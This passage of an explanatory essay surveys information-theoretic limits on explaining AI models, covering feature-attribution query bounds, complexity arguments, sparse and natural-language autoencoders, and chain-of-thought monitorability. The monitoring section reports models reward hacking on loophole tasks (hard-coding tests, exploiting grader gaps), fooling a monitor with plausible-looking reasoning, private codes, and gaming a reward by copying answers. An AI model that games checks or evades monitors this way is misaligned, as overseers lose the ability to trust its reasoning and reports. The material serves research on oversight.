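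### Finding the relevant features by querying a model

LIME and KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate SHAP values) query the model many times, each time hiding a random subset of the features, usually by replacing them with zeros or averages. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output based on which features were visible, and use the formula's weights as the explanation.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this procedure as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the set of relevant features, the model's outputs are the received signal, and the fitting procedure is the decoder. If exactly k of the d features matter, and every set of k features is equally likely in advance, the message contains

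H(S) = log₂ (number of ways to choose k features out of d)

bits. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100, so identifying the right five takes 26.2 bits. If a query provides at most 0.1 bits, that requires at least 262 queries. Among 1,000 features it takes 42.9 bits, or at least 429 queries, so ten times as many features require less than twice as many queries. An explanation that gives all 100 features a weight on a ten-point scale is far more expensive. It contains up to 332 bits, which would take more than 3,300 queries.

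The capacity C is the most information about the weights that one query can provide when the features to hide are chosen in the best possible way. T queries therefore provide at most T × C bits. With 0.1 bits each, 100 queries provide only 10 of the 26.2 bits needed, and by Fano's inequality, any method will then name the wrong set at least 58 percent of the time. Karakaya and Ercetin's theorem is stronger. If the bits needed per query stay above C as the problem and the number of queries grow together, the probability of error approaches 1 exponentially fast, regardless of the decoder's computing power.

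The proof doesn't account for information carried by the choice of which features to hide. This is harmless if the choice is random or depends only on earlier outputs. But the formal setup also allows choices that depend on the answer, which brings back the encoding problem. Someone could then reveal the relevant features by hiding exactly those, without running the model.

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory on simulated models. In one experiment, 2 of 12 features mattered. There were 66 possible pairs, so the message identifying the right one contained 6.04 bits. A decoder that tried every pair began to succeed at about the number of queries where the estimated information reached 6.04 bits. Lasso, a regression method that favours few features and resembles the one in LIME, needed more queries. Ordinary least squares, which stood in for KernelSHAP, needed more still. When there are enough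 queries for the decoder that tries every pair but too few for these standard methods, the outputs contain enough information to identify the features, but the standard methods fail to extract it.

They also argue that an explanation is recoverable whenever the required rate is below capacity. This claim is less secure, because their capacity includes information about the sizes of the weights. For example, two queries sort 12 features into at most four groups: visible in both queries, only the first, only the second, or neither. No decoder can distinguish features in the same group, even if the outputs reveal a lot about the weights' sizes.

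Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and a simulated model that added up the brightness inside a rectangle around the face. With 800 queries, a heatmap made of about 60 patches located the face, but one made of about 10,000 pixels didn't. With 300 queries, the heatmaps were accurate with well under 150 patches but failed at around 300. Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that explanations become impossible beyond a certain resolution. However, their calculation treats every set of patches of a given size as equally likely. Two opposite corners determine a rectangle, and picking two of 10,000 pixels takes at most 27 bits, so a decoder that looked only for rectangles would need much less information. Linear regression would also be expected to fail at around 300 patches, because it would have as many unknowns as observations.

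### Is the noise really noise?

The figure of 0.1 bits per query was only an assumption. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, Karakaya and Ercetin calculate the information from one query as

½ log₂(1 + V/σ²),

where V is the variance in the output due to the unknown weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, a query provides half a bit. It provides 0.1 bits if V is about 15 percent of σ².

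But most classifiers have no such noise. A network given the same partly hidden photograph twice returns the same output both times. The apparent noise is mainly the difference between the network and the linear formula, and this difference follows a pattern that a better decoder might exploit. Karakaya and Ercetin model it as Gaussian noise and acknowledge that this gives a lower bound on capacity, since Gaussian noise is the worst case for a given variance. Proving impossibility requires an upper bound. If the formula gives 0.1 bits but the true capacity is 1 bit, 27 queries might be enough instead of 262.

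In one experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin removed the random noise and added fixed interactions between pairs of features. With fewer queries than features, both regression methods kept making errors, which they attribute to a lack of information. But they tried only linear decoders. A decoder that knew the interactions could subtract them, leaving a linear problem without noise.

Counting the possible outputs gives a safer upper bound. A model that answers only "boat" or "island" can't provide more than 1 bit per query, so finding 5 relevant features among 100, which requires 26.2 bits, takes at least 27 queries, whatever the noise. No method can pass this limit, but it is a mild one, because a model that returns a probability with many decimal places could in principle provide all 26.2 bits in a single output.

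### Replacing a model with a simpler one

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) asks how accurate an explanation can be, ignoring the effort of finding it. An explanation is a simpler function g that approximates the model f. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. By the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is below K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f differ on at least one input.

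If an explanation g has a shorter program than the shortest program for the model f, then g must differ from f on at least one input. Otherwise the program for g would also compute f, and f would have a program shorter than its shortest one. The proof requires no assumptions about the data or the type of model, but the result is correspondingly weak, because g may be wrong on only one input. Suppose a network answers "boat" if it finds a mast, except for one photograph of random pixels, where it gives the opposite answer. Any program for this network has to specify that photograph, which may take a million bits. The explanation "boat if there is a mast" is much shorter and is correct for every other photograph.

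Larger errors are unavoidable for functions without any pattern. Suppose a table gives a random yes or no for every combination of 20 yes-or-no features, or about a million entries. Rao's argument shows that, almost certainly, every explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states the theorem for explanations nearly as long as the table, but the proof covers only those up to about 18 percent of its length. The wider claim is false, because a program that lists 60 percent of the answers and outputs "no" for the rest is wrong for only about 20 percent of the inputs. A trained model that works on new data isn't a random table, because it has learned some pattern.

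For more regular models, Rao assumes that the output never changes faster than some rate L, a property called Lipschitz continuity. One can then explain the model by dividing the input space into small cubes and recording one value for each. If L is 1, every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the explanation must be accurate to within 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two features and about a trillion for ten. Shorter explanations may exist. Rao also gives a lower bound on the error, but it can't hold for every function of this kind, because a model that returns its first feature satisfies the assumption and a very short program describes it exactly.

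Some such functions do need enormous explanations. The ten-dimensional space can be divided into about a million cubes of width 0.25, and a function can bulge up or down by 0.125 in each. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation accurate to within 0.1 can fit both. With two choices per cube, there are so many functions that most need an explanation about a million bits long. The required length therefore depends on how irregular the model is, and the number of features only determines how irregular it could be.

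Local explanations, which cover only the inputs near a given one, can be much shorter. Rao claims that their length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the region and δ is the permitted error. The proof works if Lr is no larger than δ, because a single value is then accurate enough for the whole region. For larger regions, the proof divides the region into smaller ones but doesn't count the bits needed to record a value for each. Even when the proof works, the explanation is not very useful. If a model outputs 0.7 and L is 1, then "about 0.7" is accurate to within 0.1 for every input within a distance of 0.1. This explanation only repeats the output, and anyone who knew L could have worked out how accurate it is for nearby inputs.

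### The quadrilemma

Rao's models always return the same output for the same input, whereas language models usually pick their words at random from a distribution. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend this kind of argument to random outputs and connect it to how well the model performs. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Apart from a logarithmic term and a constant, they prove that

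−log₂ Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x).

Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output y for the input x, and C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode y in about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the encoded output are together enough to reconstruct y from x, so their total length can't be much less than C(y | x).

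For example, suppose that the correct answer to a question is 1,000 bits long and that no shorter program can produce it from the question. If the model gives this answer a probability of one half, the first term is 1 bit, so the explanation must be about 999 bits long. Suzuki and Wang call the result a quadrilemma because four conditions can't all hold: a complex environment, a good model, a completely faithful explanation and a short one.

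The theorem sets only a weak minimum on the length of an explanation. C(y | x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant, because a program can always just print y. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, that is about 10 bits plus the constant, which excludes almost no explanations. The minimum is weak for longer outputs too. Suppose a language model always gives the same 300-word answer to a certain prompt. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, the answer itself is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to that prompt. It gives no reasons for the answer, and it takes a little over a minute to read at the speed they cite, 238 words per minute.

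They point out that the output can also include the model's internal states. Including them would make y much longer, so the bound could be more restrictive for explanations of a model's inner workings.

In this theorem, performing well means assigning a high probability to the correct output, even when no model could do so. If the correct output is a random string of 1,000 coin tosses, the best possible model assigns every string the same probability. "Fair coin tosses" is then a short and completely faithful explanation, and the inequality holds because the first term is 1,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang note that the first term doesn't always account for the complexity in this way. They also see little hope of calculating the average of C(y | x) in practice, so nobody can tell how long an explanation their bound requires for a real system.

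Suzuki and Wang give a model's own weights as an example of a faithful explanation that nobody could use. Seven billion weights at 8 bits each come to 56 billion bits, which would take about 14 years to read day and night. This rules out one explanation but doesn't show that every other complete explanation is too long. They leave approximate explanations to future work, although they advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

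### Learning about a model from its explanations

An explanation can be accurate, short and easy to find without helping the user predict what the model will do with any other input. Günther and colleagues measure whether an explanation helps by what it lets the user rule out. The user starts with a class F of functions that the model might be. The prediction for an input x₀ narrows the class to F_predict, the functions that give the same prediction. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions that would also have this explanation. To test whether the explanation helped, they draw a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, some function in F_predict gives a combination of outputs on the sample that no function in F_explain gives.

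An explanation that only repeats the prediction is never informative, because it rules out nothing new. Suppose a model has one input, its graph is known to be a straight line, and its output at 0.5 is 1. If the explanation gives the gradient there as 2, only one line remains possible, so the explanation is highly informative. If the graph may also have tiny wiggles, the same gradient is uninformative, because it might belong to a wiggle. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take any function with the right prediction and bend it near the input being explained until its gradient there matches the explanation. They can make the bend too narrow to touch any input in the sample, so the sample's outputs don't change.

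The same analysis covers SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments", together with the rule's precision. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different class. Several of the results concern decision trees, which sort inputs using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it uses for any one input.

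| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limited gradient | A limit on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP values | A tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth | A limit on the depth, or that the precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the depth, or that no closer input gets a different class |

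A counterfactual is also informative if the user knows how fast the model's score can change and sees the score at the counterfactual.

The result for SHAP is more surprising than the one for gradients, because SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour far from x₀. But with continuous features, they depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. A deep tree can put each sampled input in a region small enough to contain no such inputs, so it can produce any outputs on the sample and still have the required SHAP values. This is true even of models that add up a separate function of each feature, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. A tree of depth 3, by contrast, has at most eight different outputs. Once the sampled inputs fix all eight, the tree has too little freedom left to match the SHAP values as well.

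SHAP can also fail on simple models. If two features are always equal in the data, SHAP values still depend on how the model treats inputs where they differ. Günther and colleagues prove that the values are uninformative in this case for a class of simple functions that are constant on the squares of a grid and have an average output of zero. The bank in Anders and colleagues' lending example could similarly choose how its model treated unusual combinations of income and tax, because no real applicant had one.

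For every class in the table's middle column, the negative results hold for any finite number of explained inputs, provided that the anchors don't overlap. This is because a model can satisfy each explanation in a tiny region and behave arbitrarily everywhere else.

The theorems mostly favour simple models, but two explanations in the table are informative even for trees of any depth. These are an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and a counterfactual that is provably the closest, each of which establishes the model's answer throughout a region. Proving that an explanation meets either condition is difficult because, as with the sufficient reasons discussed earlier, one has to rule out every exception. Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods for finding counterfactuals search heuristically and can't guarantee that they have found the closest.

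### How strict is "informative"?

The definition is weak in one respect, since an explanation can meet it by ruling out behaviour in only a tiny region. Suppose a model's gradient at x₀ is 3, and the gradient can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. In one dimension, the output must then be increasing everywhere within 0.3 of x₀. If the gradient can change by 10,000 per unit, the output is only guaranteed to be increasing within 0.0003 of x₀. The explanation is informative in both cases, but it's hard to see how anyone could use it in the second case. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

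In another respect, the definition is very demanding, because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. An anchor with a precision of 0.95, for example, is uninformative for deep trees under this definition, because all the sampled inputs that satisfy the rule might be among the 5 percent of exceptions. But for ten random inputs that satisfy the rule, the chance that all are exceptions is about one in ten trillion. A user who guesses that most of them share the class of x₀ will almost certainly be right.

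In information theory, a feature with the same precision of 0.95 provides at least 0.71 of the one bit available when there are two equally common classes. A guarantee of the kind that Wäldchen and colleagues seek can therefore secure most of the available information and still be uninformative by this definition. Someone who wants to predict the model's typical behaviour can rely on an average, but someone checking that a model never refuses a certain kind of applicant needs certainty. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future research, and their theorems cover only tabular data, not text or images.

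### What each result rules out

None of these theorems rules out a short, true statement about why a model gave a particular output, such as "the network responded only to a mast".

- The query-channel theorem limits how reliably someone can discover the relevant features from a given number of queries. More queries remove the limit, and it doesn't apply to someone who can inspect the network's weights.
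- The complexity gap and the quadrilemma rule out short explanations that reproduce a complex model's behaviour exactly. The statement about the mast doesn't try to do this, and neither does a heatmap.
- Günther and colleagues' theorems rule out certain conclusions about other inputs when the user knows too little about the model. Neither more queries nor more explanations of the same kind can change this.

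In the last case, the user needs to know something about the model, but not necessarily that its rule is simple. Suppose a lender guarantees that its model reads only four columns of each loan application, without saying which, and that every column contains a category such as "employed" or "retired". An explanation that names the four columns is then informative, however complicated the model's rule is, because applicants with the same four entries must get the same decision. If the columns contained incomes to the cent, hardly any two applicants would match, and the explanation would tell the user much less.

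## What do these measures show about language models?

Most explanations so far have been selections from the input, such as patches of a photograph or columns of a loan application. Language models can also explain their answers in sentences that appear nowhere in the input. These sentences rarely recur, so precision is hard to measure, but researchers can still estimate how much information an explanation carries about the correct answer, the model's answer, the prompt or the activations inside the network. A high estimate means something different in each case.

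### Explanations that repeat the answer

Suppose a model is asked where to keep mushrooms fresh and picks "refrigerator" from five equally likely options. The explanation "mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator" gives no reason, but it identifies the answer, so it carries all log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the answer, which is the highest possible score. The explanation "mould grows slowly in the cold" will score lower if it leaves any doubt between "refrigerator" and "cellar".

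Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to remove this undeserved credit. They combine the question and the answer into a plain statement, like the one about mushrooms, and use it as a baseline B. The score is the information that the explanation R adds to the baseline:

I(Y; R | B) = I(Y; R, B) − I(Y; B).

To estimate it, they train two copies of T5 Large, a language model, to predict the answer Y. One copy receives only the baseline, and the other also receives the explanation. If the answer has a probability of 0.6 given the baseline and 0.9 with the explanation, the explanation scores log₂(0.9/0.6), or about 0.58 bits. An explanation that only repeats the baseline scores about zero, and one that lowers the probability to 0.3 scores −1 bit.

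Under this definition, a perfect predictor would give every explanation a score of zero, because the baseline already contains the answer and H(Y | B) would therefore be zero. REV can give good explanations positive scores only because its predictors sometimes fail to find the answer in the baseline. It therefore measures usable information, and stronger predictors might give the same explanation a lower score.

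On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with explanations written by people, REV gave the empty restatements low scores. Two older measures, which check whether an explanation improves a predictor's accuracy, gave them quite high scores. But Y in these calculations is whichever answer comes with the explanation, so a well-argued wrong answer can score well. In one of the experiments, the model received the correct answer before writing an explanation for it. Such an explanation can get a high score even though it played no part in choosing the answer. *RORA* (2024) also uses conditional usable information, with predictors designed to resist wording that gives the answer away, but it still measures how well an explanation supports a label.

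In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) estimated how much information an explanation shares with the input ("relevance") and how much it carries about the label ("informativeness"). They used the e-SNLI sentence pairs and explanations by ChatGPT. They first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

Relevance largely measured overlap in wording and meaning, which accounted for 57 to 60 percent of its variation with two of the three embeddings tested. Informativeness depended heavily on the embedding. With one, it was higher for explanations that a language model rated as clear and coherent. With another it was lower, and with the third there was no relationship. Neither measure could show how a model had reached the label, because the prompt gave ChatGPT the label and asked only for the reasons.

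### Information in a chain of thought

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, can influence the answer because each new word depends on everything the model has already written. Developers also use a second model, called a monitor, to check the chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out when this can help. X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the chain of thought in addition to the prompt. Then

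0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with the information in nats. If the chain of thought carries 0.02 nats about cheating, reading it can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

Developers may not know in advance which property will matter, so Anwar and colleagues focus on information about the whole output. The chain rule splits it into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

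Only I(Y; Z | X) helps the monitor. If the chain of thought reveals only which of two equally likely names a program will use for a variable, it carries 1 bit about the output and none about whether the program cheats. Information about the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. Anwar and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can also carry information about the output by quoting it, or by justifying a decision after the fact.

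A real monitor can fail even when the model's text contains the information it needs. It may misjudge what the model will do after writing the text, for instance because the text is in a private code. Or it may predict the output correctly but not recognise it as cheating. Anwar and colleagues prove that the sum of these two errors limits how far a monitor can fall short of an ideal one. They expect the second error to matter more for now, because current models are not very good at reasoning in a private code. If a model does use such a code, a copy of that model is best placed to read it.

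They also use mutual information as a reward in training. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an output. The estimate for an output is the log of its probability after its own chain of thought divided by its average probability after all 16. If an output has probability 0.5 after its own chain and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the average is 0.078 and the estimate is log₂(0.5/0.078), or 2.68 bits. As with InfoNCE, the number of candidates limits the estimate, here to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The reward is the estimate divided by the length of the output.

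The experiments used versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tasks with built-in loopholes. In the Python task, a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In the maths task, any negative number counted as correct. The third task, translating theorems into the proof-checking language Lean, accepted any statement that compiled, even an empty one. Hints and examples of cheating encouraged the model to find the loopholes in the Python and maths tasks. The monitor was also a Qwen2.5-7B model.

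On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when training rewarded only success at the task. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. When Anwar and colleagues added the reward for mutual information, the monitor stayed accurate, though less consistently on the Lean task. The model stopped cheating in Python, never cheated in maths, and cheated less in Lean.

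They also had another language model rate from 0 to 4 how fully each chain of thought covered the steps leading to the answer.

| Reward during training | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Readability ratings stayed above 3.9 throughout, so they did not indicate coverage. The coverage ratings can also be misleading. On the maths task, the reward for satisfying the monitor raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate. The judge apparently gave credit for detailed reasoning that didn't produce the answer.

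Mutual information tracks the monitor's accuracy on some tasks but not others. When the model was under pressure to satisfy the monitor, the rank correlation between the two during training was 0.93 for Python and 0.87 for maths, but −0.10 for Lean. A developer who watched only the mutual information would have had a useful warning for Python and maths, but not for Lean.

The obvious way to game the reward is to copy the answer into the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. When the prompt said that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55 percent of the chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4 percent under the ordinary prompt. The estimated information rose from 0.051 to 0.064, which they don't consider a meaningful difference, and a judge found deliberate gaming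 in only about 1 percent of cases. Copying is also a weak strategy if all 16 chains of thought contain the same answer, because the output is then equally probable after each of them. Still, the estimate rose by a quarter within 500 training steps, which is a reason to check for copying in longer runs.

### Did the text cause the answer?

An explanation written after the answer can predict it perfectly but can't have caused it. The calculation by Anwar and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it replaces one chain of thought with another and measures how the probability of the output changes. An ordinary language model's output depends only on the prompt, the text so far and random sampling, so replacing that text is a causal intervention. A positive result means some part of the chain of thought affects the output.

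Replacing a model's whole explanation can show that the text affects the answer, but not which part of the text does. Suppose a model picks option B more or less at random, writes "the answer is probably B", adds three paragraphs of reasons, and then answers B. Replacing the whole text with one that favours option C will change the answer, even if the three paragraphs have no effect. To find out whether the reasons matter, a researcher has to change them and leave the rest alone. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this kind of test by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changed.

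Mutual information can also be zero when the reasoning is essential. A model might multiply two long numbers by writing out every step, always get the right answer, and fail without the steps. The output never varies for a given prompt, so H(O | X) is zero and the chain of thought can't carry any further information about the output. Deleting the steps would show that the answer depends on them. Anwar and colleagues state that a chain of thought necessary for solving a task always has positive mutual information with the output, but this holds only if the output varies between attempts.

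Conditioning on the prompt also hides the prompt's influence. In the STRIPE-X experiment, Llama 3 often left out the sentence that determined which adjective counted. A chain of thought could leave out the same kind of sentence and still carry plenty of information about the output. Researchers can detect this omission by changing the sentence in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

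These methods all require the reasoning to appear in the text, and models may be writing out less of it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This gives researchers more reason to look at the activations directly.

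### Counting bits in a dictionary of features

An activation in a language model is a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each list as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. One entry might be active when a text is about Texas. Training usually rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active entries.

In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed a different standard, description length, which is the number of bits needed to communicate the activation using the dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 entries, 50 of them are active, and each weight takes 8 bits. Identifying the active entries takes about 486 bits and sending their weights takes another 400, for a total of about 886. Sending the activation's 4,096 numbers directly, at 8 bits each, would take 32,768.

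Doubling the size of the dictionary adds about 50 bits to the description of which 50 entries are active. The larger dictionary therefore gives a shorter description only if it needs 47 or fewer entries, whereas counting active entries would favour it at 49. At the extreme, counting entries favours a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation, which reconstructs every activation without explaining any of them. On handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that description length favoured entries for strokes over entries for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

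Giving each weight 4 bits instead of 8 would save 200 bits but make the reconstruction less accurate, so the bit counts of two dictionaries are comparable only at the same level of reconstruction error.

The two variables here are the activation and its code. A short code with little error shows that the dictionary captures regularities in the activations, but the network may not compute with anything that corresponds to the entries. The names of the entries can also be wrong. Usually a person or a model looks at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and names the entry after what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that a name can predict when an entry is active and still describe only something correlated with what the entry does.

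Interventions are again more informative. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using a related kind of dictionary, they found an entry for Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A wrong account of the Texas entry would probably have failed this test, but many wrong accounts can have a low description length.

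Interest in complete dictionaries has since declined. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether dictionaries are necessary. Researchers usually justify them by saying that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata argues that, in an early image model, this apparent mixing came mostly from fixable design problems, and that after ordinary improvements at least 99 percent of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis, but if it is right, even a very efficient dictionary could be unnecessary.

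### Turning activations into text

A more recent approach replaces the dictionary with English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of a language model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original.

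They report the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

The reconstruction score reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. A good reconstruction is possible only if the text carries a lot of information about the activation, though the score doesn't measure that information in bits. The 20 to 40 percent that wasn't reconstructed could still include whatever decided the model's answer.

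The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be in English. The descriptions are readable because both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, and because a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this starting point matters by training one pair of models on Claude's best guesses about what Qwen2.5-7B was representing, and another on statements that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims in each pair's descriptions were true of the original text.

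| Descriptions at the start | Variance explained | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two pairs preserved almost the same amount of information, but one pair's claims were true about ten times as often. Training to improve the reconstruction lowered the share of true claims from 21 percent even for the pair that started with good guesses. The model was small and the training data limited. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with about 64 percent of claims about a text's general theme and 24 percent of claims about details being true, although the variance explained was only 0.61. This again suggests that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether the claims are true.

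One reason may be that descriptions usually end by quoting the last word of the text, and even the false ones mostly quoted it correctly. A pair trained only on the final paragraph of each description still explained 0.67 of the variance. False statements may also work as a code, as the position of a pixel did for L2X. If the verbalizer tends to mention a book whenever a text is about exercise, the reconstructor can learn to treat "book" as a sign that the text is about exercise.

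Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information isn't in the exact wording. But paraphrasing preserves false claims, so this test can't detect a code made of false content. They also found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

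The researchers also checked the descriptions in ways other than reconstruction. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of the model had replied in Russian because it took an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not.

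Editing "mouse" into a description might just make the word "mouse" more likely. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the state affects the choice but argues that it need not be a belief. The edit would have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

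The same objection applies to descriptions of a model as suspecting that it is being tested. These descriptions appear more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make a test more realistic. An internal state that only tracked how artificial a prompt sounds would produce the same pattern.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

The verbalizer is itself a language model with broad general knowledge. If an activation reveals that the input mentioned the United States, the verbalizer can add that the currency is the dollar, whether or not the model under study represented that fact.

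In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions about topics such as countries, athletes and products. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations.

| Correct answers, on average | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
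|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Original text only | 64% | 68% |

Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. On most topics this did about as well as LIT, so a high score on these questions is no evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the input. When the verbalizer and the model it described had learned different facts, the descriptions often reflected what the verbalizer had learned, not what the other model had.

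REV's approach of conditioning on what is already available does not solve this problem. Here the quantity would be I(T; H | X), where T is the description, H the activation and X the input. An ordinary network always computes the same activation from the same input, so H has no uncertainty left once X is known, and the quantity is zero for every description. No amount of data from a single unmodified network can therefore separate information about the activation from information about the input. Researchers have to compare networks with different knowledge, as Li and colleagues did, or alter the activation while leaving the input alone.

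A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model it describes shares that model's knowledge, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about the activation. Success at a practical task is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and agents with access to the verbalizer's descriptions found the cause more often than agents without them. An investigator can benefit from a description that is right about the theme but wrong about the details, if other evidence confirms the lead.

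Anthropic used the descriptions in this way when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and checked the findings with independent methods. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less in future.

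## Do the bounds track what human overseers need?

Suppose that an explanation of a film-review classifier consists of ten words from the review, and someone replaces each word with a number from a secret table. Like the encryption of a photograph, this replacement is reversible, so the numbers carry exactly as much mutual information about the classifier's output as the words did. For any reversible rewriting g of an explanation Z,

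I(g(Z); Y) = I(Z; Y).

Any guarantee in bits that holds for a readable explanation also holds for an unreadable version of it. Suppose the features that explain why the classifier called the review favourable are replaced with numbers. A person who could understand the original explanation at a glance can do nothing with the numbers. The Merlin-Arthur game doesn't prevent this, because the numbers are only new names for the same features. They have the same precision, and an Arthur trained on them could reach the same completeness and soundness.

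### Bits that change no decision

An explanation can also be clear and detailed but omit what an overseer needs to know. Imagine an auditor who must decide whether a lender may use a model, and who would reject it only if it treated men and women differently. The lender's report correctly describes how the model weighs income, debts and fifty other columns, but leaves out sex, which changes one decision in a hundred. A reader of the report can still predict the other 99 percent. The report is therefore very informative, since by Fano's inequality it leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about each decision, out of 1 bit if the model accepts half of all applicants.

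Even information about the right question can be worthless. Suppose 10 of every 100 models discriminate. An auditor gains 1 point for approving a fair model, loses 20 for approving a discriminatory one, and scores zero for rejecting a model. Without further information, the auditor should reject all of them, since approving all 100 would score 90 − 200 = −110. Two tests are available.

| Test | Information about discrimination | Gain per 100 models |
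|---|---|---|
| Exposes 5 of the 10 discriminatory models | 0.19 bits | 0 points |
| Clears 20 of the 90 fair models | 0.03 bits | 20 points |

The first test leaves 95 models, of which 5 discriminate. Approving all 95 would score 90 − 100 = −10, so the auditor still rejects everything. The second test provides about a sixth as much information but lets the auditor approve 20 models safely. If the penalty were 5 points instead of 20, the auditor would approve everything by default. The first test would then add 25 points to the score, and the second would add nothing.

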